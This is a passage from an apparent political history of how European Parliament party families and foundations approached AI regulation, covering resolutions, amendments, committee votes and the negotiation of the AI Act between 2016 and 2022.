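The group's proposals on rights extended beyond the workplace. It wanted binding ethical requirements in nine listed sectors, including education, banking, employment and policing. It also wanted people to know when they were dealing with an automated system, to have the option of reaching a human, and to be able to get decisions explained, checked and corrected. An EU agency would issue binding guidelines, and a European certificate would show that a system complied. The group called misuse of biometric recognition a direct threat to democracy but asked only that its use be necessary and proportionate.

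The group repeatedly called for human control of AI. It wanted every AI system to have a permanent human review mechanism, because conditions change and a system's data goes out of date. It also wanted strict human control of all military AI and a complete ban on "killer robots", which went further than the Greens' demand for a trained operator. Military uses fall outside the AI Act, so neither group could have achieved its military demands through that law.

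The group supported precaution for applications that people might consider "dangerous until proven safe", and wrote that "controlling the pace of application and development is important". People worried about the safety of the most capable AI today could agree with both statements, but the group's stated reasons were to allow time for public and expert evaluation and to keep citizens' trust. It did not mention AI escaping human control or weapons of mass destruction. Like most groups, it wanted faster development as well as caution. It supported regulatory "sandboxes", in which developers could test risky but useful applications under supervision, and more EU investment to catch up with the United States and China.

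The party foundations concentrated on how algorithmic management affects people already working under it. In this practice, software assigns tasks, measures performance and advises managers on whom to reward or dismiss. The Foundation for European Progressive Studies (FEPS) published *No digitalisation without representation* (2021) with the Friedrich Ebert Foundation, which is close to Germany's SPD, and with French, Spanish and Italian partners. *No digitalisation without representation* argued that employers were using data mainly to extend surveillance and control, and that the pandemic had accelerated this. It proposed giving workers' representatives a say in designing the systems, and suggested that unions could do much of this by making better use of the EU's existing data protection law, the GDPR.

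Later studies made the same argument with more evidence. *Algorithms by and for the Workers*, by Juego, Kuldova and Oosterwijk, examined how these techniques affect workers' rights, dignity and well-being, and favoured co-determination, in which employees share in company decisions. For *Computer in command* (2024), FEPS and Nordic think tanks surveyed more than 6,000 union members in Denmark, Sweden, Norway and Finland. In sectors such as warehousing and telemarketing, 76% experienced at least one form of algorithmic management. They reported less autonomy, heavier workloads, more stress and more worry about their jobs.

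The 76% figure is useful for those sectors but not for the whole economy, and it includes both workers subject to a single form of algorithmic management and workers whom software directs all day. The survey also cannot separate the effect of the software from the effect of the jobs, and warehouse and telemarketing work was stressful before employers used algorithms to manage it.

The Friedrich Ebert Foundation aimed its own reports at unions. Its *AI and Algorithmic Management in European Services Sectors* described how the software gives managers detailed control over individuals and leaves workers with far less information than their employer. It advised unions to bargain over the software and warned companies that some vendors sell them "snake oil". The foundation's *Algorithmisches Management*, which a Central European labour institute prepared for the service workers' federation UNI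 Europa, found that workers expected even more openness from employers than their unions did.

Human control means something different in these studies than in the AI Act. Under the Act, the person who oversees a high-risk system in a company works for the employer. The foundations complained that managers already had too much control and that software increased it. A recruiter who can overrule a ranking of applicants would satisfy the Act's rule but not the foundations, which wanted workers to have a say before the company bought the system.

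By then the social democrats had moved on from the arguments of 2017, when Delvaux and her colleagues mostly asked whether there would be enough work and how people without it would live. The foundations assumed that people would have jobs and asked who would be in charge of them.

### The liberals

Liberals described AI mainly as an opportunity that Europe could miss. When the special committee adopted its report in 2022, Renew Europe warned in a statement republished by IEU Monitoring that if the EU did not set standards for "human-centred" AI, others would, which could harm Europe's economies, security and democratic systems. The group called for one regulatory framework for the whole Union, which it said would make the EU a leader in AI and a setter of global standards. Andrus Ansip, a former prime minister of Estonia who negotiated the text for Renew, called the report "a good vision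 paper".

The same optimism appears in the liberals' work on Parliament's 2020 ethics resolution. Adrián Vázquez Lázara, a Spanish member of Renew, proposed new opening recitals, listed in Parltrack's *134 Amendments of Adrián VÁZQUEZ LÁZARA related to 2020/2012(INL)*. He wanted the text to state that AI could improve lives, foster prosperity and help in health, farming, energy and transport, and that the EU needed it to reach the climate goals of its Green Deal. Greens would have agreed that AI can save energy, but their working group had also asked how much energy and raw material the machines consume.

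The European Liberal Forum published a book-length treatment only in 2024, when the AI Act was already finished. *The Regulation of Artificial Intelligence: Shaping Governance and Power Relations for a Liberal Future* (Aristovnik, Ravšelj and Tomaževič, 2024) therefore came too late to influence the law.

On rights, liberals worried most about state surveillance. In September 2022 Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal and one of the AI Act's two rapporteurs, said Europeans needed to be free from "the risks of mass surveillance" in public spaces, and his group backed a ban on live facial recognition. According to Biometric Update's *EU parliament majority now in favor of banning AI surveillance in public*, he had opposed such a ban earlier that year.

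### The EPP and the Martens Centre

On 19 February 2020, the day the Commission opened its consultation on regulating AI, the EPP Group and the Greens each issued a statement. In the EPP Group's *Europe must set rules for global standards on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), group vice-chair Esteban González Pons asked for a "human-centric, risk-based and balanced" framework, with liability rules and legal certainty for developers and users. His colleague Esther de Lange wanted fast grants for small firms, less bureaucracy and European data centres, to make Europe technologically independent.

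In Greens/EFA's *A boost for innovation and anti-discrimination* (2020), Kim van Sparrentak wanted to end "turbo-charged tech capitalism", but she too welcomed the distinction between high-risk and low-risk uses, which she thought would help innovation. The largest centre-right group and the Greens had both accepted the AI Act's basic design fourteen months before the Commission proposed it. González Pons also called on Facebook and other social networks to make their algorithms transparent because he thought they were challenging democracy, a demand one might have expected from the Greens.

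The two families disagreed more about how to respond to public unease. The Green working group's first recommendation was a public debate, so that citizens could influence how the technology developed. On its web page *We embrace the potential of Artificial Intelligence and robotics*, the EPP Group regretted that "too many citizens are wary of technological change" and wanted to reassure them that their lives would become better and healthier.

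The Martens Centre, the EPP's foundation, published a more critical view after the Commission released its draft. Lilkov (2021), in *Regulating artificial intelligence in the EU*, supported binding rules because he thought neither ethical guidelines nor industry self-regulation would be enough, but he doubted that the draft would work as written.

Lilkov also questioned the bans. The draft prohibited AI that manipulates people subliminally in ways that cause physical or psychological harm. He asked where the threshold for psychological harm lay and how anyone could prove that an algorithm had caused it. He thought the ban might have no practical value, even though recommendation systems on social media can lead users to extremist content. He also pointed out that the ban on facial recognition covered only live use by the police, leaving out the analysis of recorded footage and uses such as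 crowd control or public health. He cited campaigners for a stricter law, who had made the same points, and the EU's data protection authorities.

Lilkov also had doubts about enforcement and cost. Many national data protection authorities had struggled to enforce the GDPR for lack of staff and money, and he expected the same for AI. A study for the Commission had estimated the cost of compliance at close to €10,000 for an AI product, or up to €30,000 with extra services or staff. Lilkov treated these figures as approximate and did not use them to argue against the law. He reasoned that without common EU rules, companies would face different national rules and pay more. He wanted more help for small firms than the draft offered, because its regulatory sandboxes depended on how active each national administration was.

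He did not discuss loss of control or severe harm from very capable systems. This omission is understandable because he was commenting on the 2021 draft, which regulated uses of AI and had no rules for general-purpose models.

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 changed how the EPP wrote about AI. The EPP Group's *Conclusions of the Special Committee on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age* is undated, but its references to the 2024 elections place it around the start of that year. It reprints the committee's 2022 report with a new introduction. The group's chairman, Manfred Weber, wrote that "new powerful AI systems, such as ChatGPT" needed guardrails. Eva Maydell and Axel Voss, who had led the EPP's work on the committee, wrote that AI could "harm us like nothing else" and wanted the Commission's new AI Office to ensure proper supervision of the most advanced systems.

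Maydell and Voss listed harms that come from people misusing AI or using it badly: online dangers to children, biased hiring algorithms, deepfakes and disinformation before elections, and social scoring and mass surveillance by authoritarian states. They did not say what was special about the most advanced systems, as an argument about frontier safety would. They were at least as worried about too much caution, writing that stifling innovation was "a risk in itself", and they counted exemptions for research and open source, and the regulatory burdens they had prevented, among their group's achievements. On work, they promised well-paid jobs and expected AI to raise European productivity by 11 to 37 percent by 2035, a range so wide that it suggests the effect was highly uncertain.

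ECR members, conservatives to the EPP's right, expressed their views on AI in parliamentary work. In February 2019 Ashley Fox, a British Conservative, presented the industry committee's report on an industrial policy for AI and robotics (European Parliament, *Μια ολοκληρωμένη ευρωπαϊκή βιομηχανική πολιτική για την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη και τη ρομποτική*, 2019, Greek edition of the record).

### Did the papers reach the amendments?

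Some proposals from the groups' papers later appeared in amendments, but the ideas were usually older than the papers, so the amendments alone don't show that the papers shaped the groups' work in Parliament.

In a November 2020 paper, the S&D asked for an EU agency for AI. Social democratic members proposed one again in December 2021, in amendment 826 to the special committee's draft resolution (European Parliament, 2022). Their agency would review incident reports from national authorities every year, write technical guidance, and advise small firms. Delvaux had already asked for an agency in May 2016, so the demand was not new when the paper appeared. The paper is good evidence that the social democrats still wanted an agency after Parliament had softened her request.

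The Greens' 2016 paper has a similar timing problem. According to Reda, Greens/EFA members suggested the Delvaux report's call for independent bodies to hold the design instructions and source code of implants and other devices, so that someone could maintain them if the manufacturer went bankrupt. This fits the working group's recommendations on implants, but members had tabled their amendments to the report in October 2016, a month before the working group settled its position. The same few people were probably writing both at once.

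The environment is a better test, because the paper came more than six years before the result. The working group had asked developers to minimise the ecological footprint of robots and AI. *A plausible approach for the "Ecological Alignment" of AI* (Gailhofer, Führ and Gröger) describes a whole series of environmental requirements that Parliament added in its version of the AI Act, adopted in June 2023. None of them were in the Commission's draft. The Greens claimed credit on the day of the vote in a Greens/EFA press release, *Breakthrough for regulating AI and banning discriminatory technologies* (2023). Their claim is plausible, since they had raised the subject earlier and more precisely than the other groups. But a group's own press release is weak evidence of its influence, and the S&D had also asked for an environmentally sustainable approach in 2020.

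Groups also departed from their own papers. The S&D's 2020 paper would have allowed biometric recognition where it was necessary and proportionate, but by September 2022 Biometric Update counted the group among the supporters of a ban on live facial recognition in public. The group's position on work in the AI Act did match its paper.

### The four concerns compared

The families differed most on work and least on human control, which they all supported in some form. None of them showed much concern about the most capable AI, partly because most of these documents were written before ChatGPT. That is not the only reason, because politicians already knew the idea and left it to scientists. Delvaux had raised the loss of control in Parliament in 2016, and the Greens' guests in Vienna discussed machines more intelligent than humans in 2018.

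The liberal row of the table relies partly on amendments and speeches, which are also the evidence for the ECR's views.

| Family | Human control | Work | Rights | Most capable AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greens | A trained human decides on lethal force; a person is always liable | Missing from the 2016 recommendations; basic income, and sometimes robot taxes, in national parties | Ownership of implants, data protection, later a ban on biometric surveillance | Albrecht warned of losing control, in general terms; singularity debated in 2018 and thought remote |
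| Social democrats | Permanent human review of every system; ban on killer robots | The main theme: a share of the gains, a say for workers, an "AI tax" | Explanation and correction of decisions; option to reach a human | Precaution and control over the pace of development, for the sake of evaluation and trust |
| Liberals | "Human-centred" AI as a European standard | Prosperity; opposition to a robot tax in 2017 | Non-discrimination; freedom from mass surveillance | Three members tried to delete Delvaux's warning in 2016 |
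| EPP | "Human-centric" rules; people should know when they deal with AI | New, well-paid jobs; unbiased hiring | Protection of children; no social scoring or mass surveillance | Supervision of the most advanced systems, without mention of losing control |

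## 2018–2022: from Parliament's resolutions to the Commission's proposal

After 2017, Parliament took up one subject at a time instead of trying to cover robots and AI in a single text. Its *Report on artificial intelligence in a digital age* (2022) lists ten resolutions from September 2018 to October 2021 with AI, automated decisions or autonomous weapons in the title. The table shows the most relevant ones, and its last row gives the vote on the 2022 report.

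| Date | Subject | Rapporteur | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2018 | Autonomous weapons | None (joint motion by several groups) | 566 | 47 | 73 |
| 12 February 2019 | Industrial policy | Ashley Fox, ECR | 572 | 54 | 45 |
| 20 October 2020 | Ethics | Ibán García del Blanco, S&D | 559 | 44 | 88 |
| 20 October 2020 | Intellectual property | Stéphane Séjourné, Renew | 612 | 66 | 13 |
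| 6 October 2021 | Policing and criminal law | Petar Vitanov, S&D | 377 | 248 | 62 |
| 3 May 2022 | AI in a digital age | Axel Voss, EPP | 495 | 34 | 102 |

Every resolution except the one on policing passed by such a wide margin that the vote totals are weak evidence of any one party family's priorities. The drafts and signed amendments are more useful.

### Weapons and industrial policy

In the 2018 resolution, Parliament asked the member states to adopt a common position on lethal autonomous weapons that required "meaningful human control" over a weapon's critical functions, and to pursue talks on an international ban. Parliament has little power over defence, but part of its demand became law in the 2021 regulation on the European Defence Fund, which bans EU funding for lethal autonomous weapons that do not allow meaningful human control over strikes against humans.

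Fox, by contrast, told the chamber that he wanted "a positive report" and that members should not be "a Parliament of Luddites", according to the European Parliament's *A mesterséges intelligenciára és a robotikára vonatkozó átfogó európai iparpolitika* (2019), the Hungarian edition of the debate record. He also complained that the committees had argued for six months over which should lead, leaving him four months to write the text.

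Members noted that "AI" covers everything from simple automation to general AI, and concluded that lawmakers should be cautious about a comprehensive AI law and consider rules for each sector instead, the kind of approach the ECR favoured. But the European Parliament's official summary, *Comprehensive European industrial policy on artificial intelligence and robotics*, also records a request to consider an EU agency. The agency would classify algorithms by their potential harm to citizens, investigate suspected violations of human rights, and approve or reject sensitive uses such as those in private healthcare. It would have had more power over individual systems than any EU body has under the AI Act. Both camps got something they wanted, which helps to explain the 572 votes.

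In the short debate, Caroline Nagtegaal, a Dutch liberal, wanted Europe to invest in its entrepreneurs so that China would not lead the world in AI by 2030. João Ferreira of the far-left GUE/NGL group wanted shorter working hours without loss of pay. Michaela Šojdrová, a Czech member of the EPP, disagreed with the caution in Fox's text. She wanted harmonised rules for autonomous robots soon because some member states were already writing their own.

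Eugen Freund, an Austrian social democrat, came closest to repeating Delvaux's earlier warning. In a written statement, he said that people must never lose control of AI and that EU regulation to keep it controllable was extremely urgent. His examples were disinformation and autonomous weapons, so he was probably thinking more of misuse than of machines that nobody could stop.

### Von der Leyen's promise

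In July 2019, five months after Parliament had advised caution, Ursula von der Leyen promised to propose legislation on the "human and ethical implications" of AI within her first 100 days in office. She made the promise in the political guidelines she presented as a candidate for Commission president. Parliament elected her with 383 votes, nine more than she needed, and she depended on social democrats and liberals as well as her own EPP. But the promise is too general to credit to any one of these groups.

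She also promised to answer with a legislative act whenever a majority of all MEPs formally requested one. The promise gave MEPs a reason to write their next requests as draft laws, and García del Blanco attached a complete draft regulation to his ethics report.

On 19 February 2020 the Commission responded to the 100-day deadline with a White Paper, a consultation document, rather than a law. The paper proposed binding rules only for high-risk AI. An application would count as high-risk if significant risks were likely both in its sector and in the way people used it. Some uses, including recruitment and remote biometric identification, would always count as high-risk. By the time Parliament's committees began work on ethics that spring, the Commission had already decided to legislate and had outlined how.

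### The ethics resolution, from draft to vote

García del Blanco's draft regulation applied to all AI, robotics and related technologies. After an impartial outside assessment, a national authority would decide which of them were high-risk and monitor those more closely. A new European agency would coordinate the national authorities and develop a certificate of ethical compliance.

Members tabled 1,489 amendments in the legal affairs committee and the committees that advised it, according to Parltrack. Alexandra Geese, a German Green, signed 195 of them. In the first two listed in Parltrack's *195 Amendments of Alexandra GEESE related to 2020/2012(INL)*, she expressed "serious concerns" that consumer, data protection and product safety law could not deal with the risks of AI, and called ethical guidance a good starting point but not enough. Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat who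 later became one of the AI Act's rapporteurs, wanted the rules to cover the development, deployment and use of AI and to bind all developers. He also asked for the highest level of consumer protection, in Parltrack's *59 Amendments of Brando BENIFEI related to 2020/2012(INL)*.

The liberals, by contrast, wanted a narrower regulation. Séjourné, the group's negotiator and later an EU commissioner, signed 142 amendments on 29 May 2020, and Parltrack's *Activities of Stéphane SÉJOURNÉ related to 2020/2012(INL)* lists them all. His main change was to limit the regulation to high-risk technologies and to list these exhaustively in an annex, which the Commission could revise every six months if necessary. A technology would belong on the list if people used it in a sector where, "given the characteristics of the activities typically undertaken", significant risks were likely, and if the way they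 used it also made such risks likely. This test is almost word for word the one in the White Paper, so on this point the Commission's idea entered Parliament's text through a liberal amendment.

Séjourné also deleted the proposed agency. He asked the Commission to assess whether any European body was needed, and to consider giving the job to an existing one, such as the EU's cybersecurity agency or the Ombudsman. He struck out duties to design AI so that it supported democracy, workers' rights and gender balance and narrowed digital divides, and deleted the passages that made developers, deployers and users responsible for environmental harm. He wanted non-binding guidelines in place of some of these provisions.

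He was stricter than the draft about the state. He proposed a new article requiring public authorities to assess the effect on fundamental rights when they used high-risk AI for decisions that significantly and directly affected people's rights, and to have a human verify those decisions. He named mass surveillance and predictive policing as possible misuses, and added a right to seek redress. A liberal was therefore asking for a fundamental rights impact assessment three years before Parliament put one in the AI Act. The Commission's expert group had already recommended such assessments in 2019. He wanted them only for public authorities, which is closer to the final law than Parliament's much broader text of 2023.

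Séjourné limited the draft's requirements for human control to high-risk technologies but did not weaken them. People still had to be able to oversee a technology at any time and to regain control of it, if necessary by altering or halting it. I know of no party family that tried to remove these requirements.

Parliament's October resolution combined the two approaches. Séjourné got a regulation aimed at high-risk technologies, an annex listing them, and coordination by the Commission or existing EU bodies instead of a new agency. García del Blanco kept the European certificate and shorter versions of the duties on elections, workers' rights and gender equality. The annex also covered employment and education, which were not among Séjourné's example sectors (healthcare, transport, energy and finance). The resolution also kept the right to redress.

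On the same day, Parliament adopted a resolution on liability and Séjourné's resolution on intellectual property. In Séjourné's, members said that giving AI legal personality would not be appropriate, and that any rights in AI-generated works should belong to natural or legal persons. Three years earlier, Parliament had voted to keep "electronic persons" as an option for the Commission to study.

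### An old phrase in a new place

The surviving clause of Delvaux's warning, that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity in the long term, reappeared in the culture committee's early 2020 draft opinion on Séjourné's intellectual property report. The first paragraph stated that AI "may surpass human intellectual capacity", and the draft continued that there was "therefore" a need for safeguards such as human control and verification of AI decisions.

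The 2017 resolution dealt with superhuman AI and human control in separate recitals. The culture committee's draft joined them, making the prospect of superhuman AI a reason for human control. But it kept the safeguard of control and verification that Max Andersson had written for everyday algorithms, and it did not explain how people would verify the decisions of something more intelligent than they were.

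Two French members proposed changes to the paragraph in April 2020. Laurence Farreng of Renew wanted the human control to be "regular" (Parltrack, *7 Amendments of Laurence FARRENG related to 2020/2015(INI)*). François-Xavier Bellamy of the EPP proposed looking into marketing authorisation for products made with AI, as happens in other fields (Parltrack, *4 Amendments of François-Xavier BELLAMY related to 2020/2015(INI)*). Parltrack's amendment pages run deleted and added words together, so they don't show whether either member also wanted to cut the claim about surpassing humans.

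Bellamy added to a later paragraph that systems which learn by reinforcement, meaning by trial and reward, can become unpredictable to their designers, so it was urgent to settle who was responsible for them. Few members before ChatGPT described a technical reason why a machine might not do what its makers intended. Bellamy's remedy was legal responsibility and traceability, which fits an opinion about copyright.

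### The proposal of April 2021

The Commission's proposal, published on 21 April 2021, already had most of the structure of today's AI Act. The Commission proposed banning four practices, including social scoring by public authorities and, with exceptions, live facial recognition by the police in public places. Its list of high-risk uses covered eight areas. For everything else, it proposed only voluntary codes of conduct, apart from labels for chatbots and deepfakes.

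The Commission gave Parliament some credit, writing in a recital reproduced by Parltrack that the law would protect ethical principles "as specifically requested by the European Parliament", with a footnote to the ethics resolution. The table compares Parliament's main requests with the proposal.

| Parliament's request | The Commission's proposal |
|---|---|
| Binding duties for high-risk AI, listed in an annex (2020) | Taken up, with the Commission's own list of uses |
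| Human oversight, and the ability to halt a system (2017, 2020) | Taken up for high-risk systems |
| European certificate of ethical compliance (2020) | Changed: a CE mark, which makers could give to most systems in the listed uses after an internal check |
| EU agency (2017, 2019) | Changed: a board of national authorities, chaired by the Commission |
| Duties on the environment (2020) | Changed: voluntary codes of conduct |
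| Duties on elections, workers' rights and gender equality (2020) | Dropped as general duties |
| Right to redress (2020) | Dropped |
| Limits on autonomous weapons (2018) | Outside the law, which excludes military uses |

The first two rows are the weakest evidence of Parliament's influence, although they look like its successes. The White Paper had already focused on high risk, and treated recruitment software as high-risk, eight months before the ethics resolution. Human oversight could have come from several sources. Parliament had asked for it in 2017, but it was also the first of seven requirements in the ethics guidelines that the Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI published in April 2019. The group had 52 members from companies, universities and civil society.

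Those guidelines explain the content of the high-risk duties better than Parliament's resolutions do. The group's requirements were human agency and oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy and data governance, transparency, non-discrimination and fairness, societal and environmental well-being, and accountability. The Commission turned oversight, robustness, data governance and transparency into separate legal duties, covered fairness mainly through data quality, and left environmental well-being to the voluntary codes. In the memorandum accompanying the proposal, it wrote that the duties derived from the guidelines, which more than 350 organisations had tried out.

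The proposal took its form from EU product safety law, which has regulated toys, machines and medical devices in much the same way for decades. Legislation sets general safety requirements, and standards bodies work out the technical details. The manufacturer checks that its product complies, or for riskier goods has an outside body check it, and attaches a CE mark. National authorities then inspect products on the market. The Commission applied this scheme to hiring software and exam grading as well as to machines.

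The choice of product safety law also explains most of what disappeared between Parliament's resolutions and the Commission's proposal. Product safety law concerns manufacturers and inspectors, so it offers no obvious way for a job applicant to challenge a decision. A manufacturer can test software for accuracy, but certifying that it respects workers' rights is much harder because that depends on how the employer uses it. The social democrats and Greens therefore had to win these points again as amendments to a law that was not designed for them. The Martens Centre's Lilkov and the social democratic foundations came to the bill from opposing political positions, but both had reason to complain that its approach suited AI poorly.

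Party politics within the Commission may have mattered too. The EPP and the liberals had both asked for a risk-based law that would not burden small firms, and von der Leyen came from the EPP and Vestager from the liberals. But the Greens had also accepted the risk-based design, so the proposal is not good evidence that the centre-right prevailed.

### Policing, October 2021

Vitanov, a Bulgarian social democrat, brought his report on AI in criminal law to the plenary almost six months after the Commission's proposal. Members used it to call for a permanent ban on automated recognition of people in public spaces, whereas the Commission had allowed exceptions for the police. They also opposed predictive policing of individuals, private facial recognition databases and social scoring. The social democrats, Greens, liberals and the Left supplied most of the 377 votes in favour, and most EPP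 members voted against. This was the first of these resolutions to show where the majorities on the AI Act might lie, and an early sign of the fight over biometric surveillance.

### The special committee

On 18 June 2020 Parliament set up a Special Committee on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age (AIDA) to study AI and recommend a long-term plan. The liberal Dragoș Tudorache chaired it, and Axel Voss, the EPP member who had trimmed Delvaux's warning in 2016, wrote its report. The committee could not amend the AI Act, but several of its members, including Tudorache and Benifei, would soon negotiate it.

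After some hearings, the AIDA committee published working papers to which each political group could add a statement. The European Parliament's *AIDA Working Paper on ‘AI and the Future of Democracy’* (2021) includes six statements, one from every group except the ECR.

- The EPP wanted "proportionate and human-centric" rules, strong enforcement and campaigns to inform the public about AI's advantages and risks.
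- The S&D wanted to classify AI used in courts and democratic processes as high-risk, and said that automated replies to disinformation could never replace legislation.
- Renew wanted clear rules against mass surveillance and social scoring by European governments, and an alliance of democracies to set standards.
- The Greens questioned the business model of the big technology platforms.
- The Left criticised the Commission's new proposal for putting innovation ahead of human rights and called for a complete ban on facial recognition and biometric mass surveillance.
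- Identity and Democracy, the far-right group, wrote almost entirely about foreign disinformation.

These statements are less independent than they look. The Greens condemned "mass surveillance, mass social scoring by the state, or discrimination in Europe", the exact words Tudorache had used when he opened the hearing. The S&D's request was already in the Commission's proposal, published six days after the hearing. All the groups were answering questions about democracy and elections, so it is unsurprising that none wrote about losing control of AI.

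### What members said in the hearings

In *Navigating the AI frontier*, Allessia Chiappetta (2023), a legal scholar at York University in Toronto, studied the language the committee's members used when questioning experts. She chose two hearings from autumn 2021, one on bias and the other on data strategy; together they involved 24 members and about 3.3 hours of discussion. She sorted 42 statements by members into three themes (risk, bias and regulation), using eleven finer codes, and examined what the language implied about power and race.

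Nearly everyone accepted that AI can discriminate. Pernando Barrena Arza of the Left cited Austrian software that scored jobseekers on their prospects and Dutch algorithms used to detect benefit fraud, mostly in poorer neighbourhoods. The exception was Kosma Złotowski of the ECR, who asked whether a decision based on objective, well-structured data could be discriminatory, and suggested that overriding it might amount to "manipulating the technology" to suit a political view.

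Members also disagreed about human oversight. Kim van Sparrentak of the Greens asked whether some decisions should be left entirely to people who could explain them, "rather than an algorithm with a human somewhere in the loop". That would have gone further than the Commission's proposal, under which a person supervises a system that still makes the recommendation.

Chiappetta concluded that members distrusted AI, wanted the EU to regulate it and did not understand it well enough. She also argued that some thought of it as sentient, but her evidence for that is thin. Her main example is Gilles Lebreton of Identity and Democracy, who asked whether AI could now create its own selection criteria and so its own bias. Systems that learn from data do find criteria nobody wrote down, so his question was sensible and did not imply a conscious machine. Adriana Maldonado López, a Spanish social democrat,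 is a better example of overconfidence, because she expected AI systems to correct their own biases.

Chiappetta acknowledges that members' questions may reflect their party's line more than their own views, and that two hearings cannot represent the whole committee. She chose these hearings partly because they were relevant to discrimination, so the study is useful on rights but cannot show how much members cared about other issues.

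### Voss's draft and the amendments

In the European Parliament's *Draft report on artificial intelligence in a digital age* (2 November 2021), Voss described a "fight for survival" in which the EU might become "a digital colony" of China, the United States and other states. He called AI the control centre of a new "data layer", which he compared to a fifth element after air, earth, water and fire. He expected AI to add more than €11 billion to the world economy by 2030 and compared that sum to China's GDP; the figure in the final report is €11 trillion.

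Members answered with more than 1,100 amendments. Some concerned who should enforce the AI Act, since Voss preferred a board of existing authorities to "a costly new EU Agency". The European Parliament's *Amendments 826* (2021) records several positions within the S&D, of which the call for an agency is only the first. Eva Kaili and four colleagues copied the proposal for a powerful agency from Fox's 2019 resolution, including its power to approve or reject uses. The same five members called for a board in another amendment. Miapetra Kumpula-Natri signed five amendments on the subject, only some of which called for an agency.

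The liberals were not united either. Andrus Ansip and Séjourné signed one amendment saying that they "strongly" preferred the board, and another, with Tudorache, that dropped the comparison. A signature may therefore mean only that a member wanted an option to be available in the negotiations. The Greens deleted both the board and the preference and asked only for adequate resources.

The EPP and the Greens proposed almost identical paragraphs in favour of regulatory sandboxes, but only the EPP wanted them to "detect regulatory obstacles to innovation".

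Data protection was harder to settle. Voss and 14 EPP colleagues wrote of "GDPR flaws such as its low-compliance rate" and concluded that courts and regulators acting after the fact could not keep up with technology. In January 2022 the groups still disagreed about how the AI law should fit with the GDPR, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, Damian Boeselager insists on need to fight against discrimination*. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, last sticking points of Axel Voss’ report debated* reported that by 10 February the negotiators had finished only the first chapter and parts of the second.

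The journalist Luca Bertuzzi (2022) reports in *EU lawmakers adopt recommendations on Artificial Intelligence* that members from the left to the centre made Voss remove his calls to reform the GDPR, and that the warning about a digital colony was also cut. Colleagues accused Voss of using the report to influence the AI Act. He kept the risk-based approach, the sandboxes and a passage on AI in law enforcement, while the negotiators left out facial recognition. Parliamentary officials told Bertuzzi not to exaggerate the report's importance for the law.

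The Left also got a change it had requested, although it voted against the report. In the first amendment of the European Parliament's *Amendements 1* (2021), it asked to add the treaty article on data protection to the report's legal references, and the final text cites that article.

The committee adopted the text on 22 March 2022 by 25 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions. The European Parliament's *Procès-verbal de la réunion du mardi 22 mars 2022* (2022) shows that every compromise amendment passed and that the original amendments covered by them lapsed. The plenary vote in May followed the same pattern; HowTheyVote.eu's *Report on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age* breaks it down by group.

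| Group | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPP | 155 | 0 | 0 |
| S&D | 132 | 0 | 1 |
| Renew | 95 | 1 | 0 |
| Greens/EFA | 63 | 0 | 2 |
| ECR | 3 | 0 | 51 |
| Identity and Democracy | 22 | 2 | 34 |
| The Left | 0 | 26 | 8 |
| Non-attached | 25 | 5 | 6 |

Four groups that had argued for months over data protection and Europe's decline voted together almost without exception. The ECR abstained, although one of its members had written the 2019 resolution. Voss had not changed his mind about the passage he lost. He again warned of "digital colonies" in the plenary debate, according to Science|Business' *Parliament gives EU a push to move faster on artificial intelligence* (2022).

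### Superintelligence as a hypothetical fear

In his draft, Voss also discussed loss of control more directly than any of the other texts did, but only to dismiss it. He wrote that many fears about AI rested on "hypothetical concepts" such as general AI, superintelligence and the singularity. These could in theory shift power from humans to AI and create machines able to "break free from human control", but there were "significant doubts" that anyone could build them. He described the vast majority of existing systems as almost or completely risk-free, and elsewhere said there was no need to rewrite all laws "to prevent intelligent machines from taking over".

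The committee softened both the reassurances and the warnings. In the final version, it still described general AI and superintelligence as hypothetical, but no longer called the doubts "significant". It described most systems as "low-risk" rather than risk-free, and wrote that legislators must deal with harms that AI already causes, such as racial and sex discrimination. It replaced the words about machines breaking free with a statement that general AI and superintelligence could in theory lead to machines "outperforming human intelligence in many areas".

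The legal affairs committee had made much the same cut to Delvaux's warning in 2017. This time the effect was different, because Voss had mentioned the danger only to call it speculative. The members who wanted attention for discrimination had a good argument against his complacency about present systems, and they won. But they left his judgement about future systems almost unchanged, and the only reason the text gave for it was the limits of current technology.

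The committee wrote that AI could solve only clearly defined tasks in niches such as chess or image recognition. This was already out of date, because in 2020 OpenAI had released GPT-3, a language model that could translate, summarise and write simple code. The company released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than seven months after the plenary vote, while Parliament's committees were still negotiating the AI Act.

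## 2021–2026: negotiators, amendments and votes on the AI Act

Parliament took more than seven months after the Commission's proposal to decide which committees would handle the bill. The plenary referred it to the internal market committee (IMCO) on 8 June 2021, and four other committees objected. The European Parliament's *Pöytäkirja* (2022), a set of IMCO minutes, records their claims. The civil liberties committee (LIBE) wanted to lead jointly, the legal affairs and industry committees challenged IMCO's lead, and the culture committee asked for a formal say over parts of the text.

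In October the committee chairs recommended that legal affairs share the lead with IMCO and that civil liberties get a smaller role. On 1 December the leaders of the political groups overruled them and replaced legal affairs with civil liberties, ending what Table.Media's *AI regulation* (2021) called seven months of dispute. The minutes give no reason for the change. It mattered because legal affairs had written the robotics and ethics resolutions, with their stress on liability, while civil liberties deals with policing and data protection and had just produced Vitanov's resolution against facial recognition.

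### Who negotiated

IMCO's rapporteur was Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat, and LIBE's was Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal who had chaired the special committee. The European Union's summary of the procedure lists the shadow rapporteurs, and most groups had one for each committee.

| Group | Negotiators |
|---|---|
| S&D | Brando Benifei (rapporteur), Petar Vitanov |
| Renew | Dragoș Tudorache (rapporteur), Svenja Hahn |
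| EPP | Deirdre Clune, Axel Voss |
| Greens/EFA | Sergey Lagodinsky, Kim van Sparrentak |
| ECR | Kosma Złotowski, Rob Rooken |
| Identity and Democracy | Jean-Lin Lacapelle, Jaak Madison |
| The Left | Cornelia Ernst, Kateřina Konečná |

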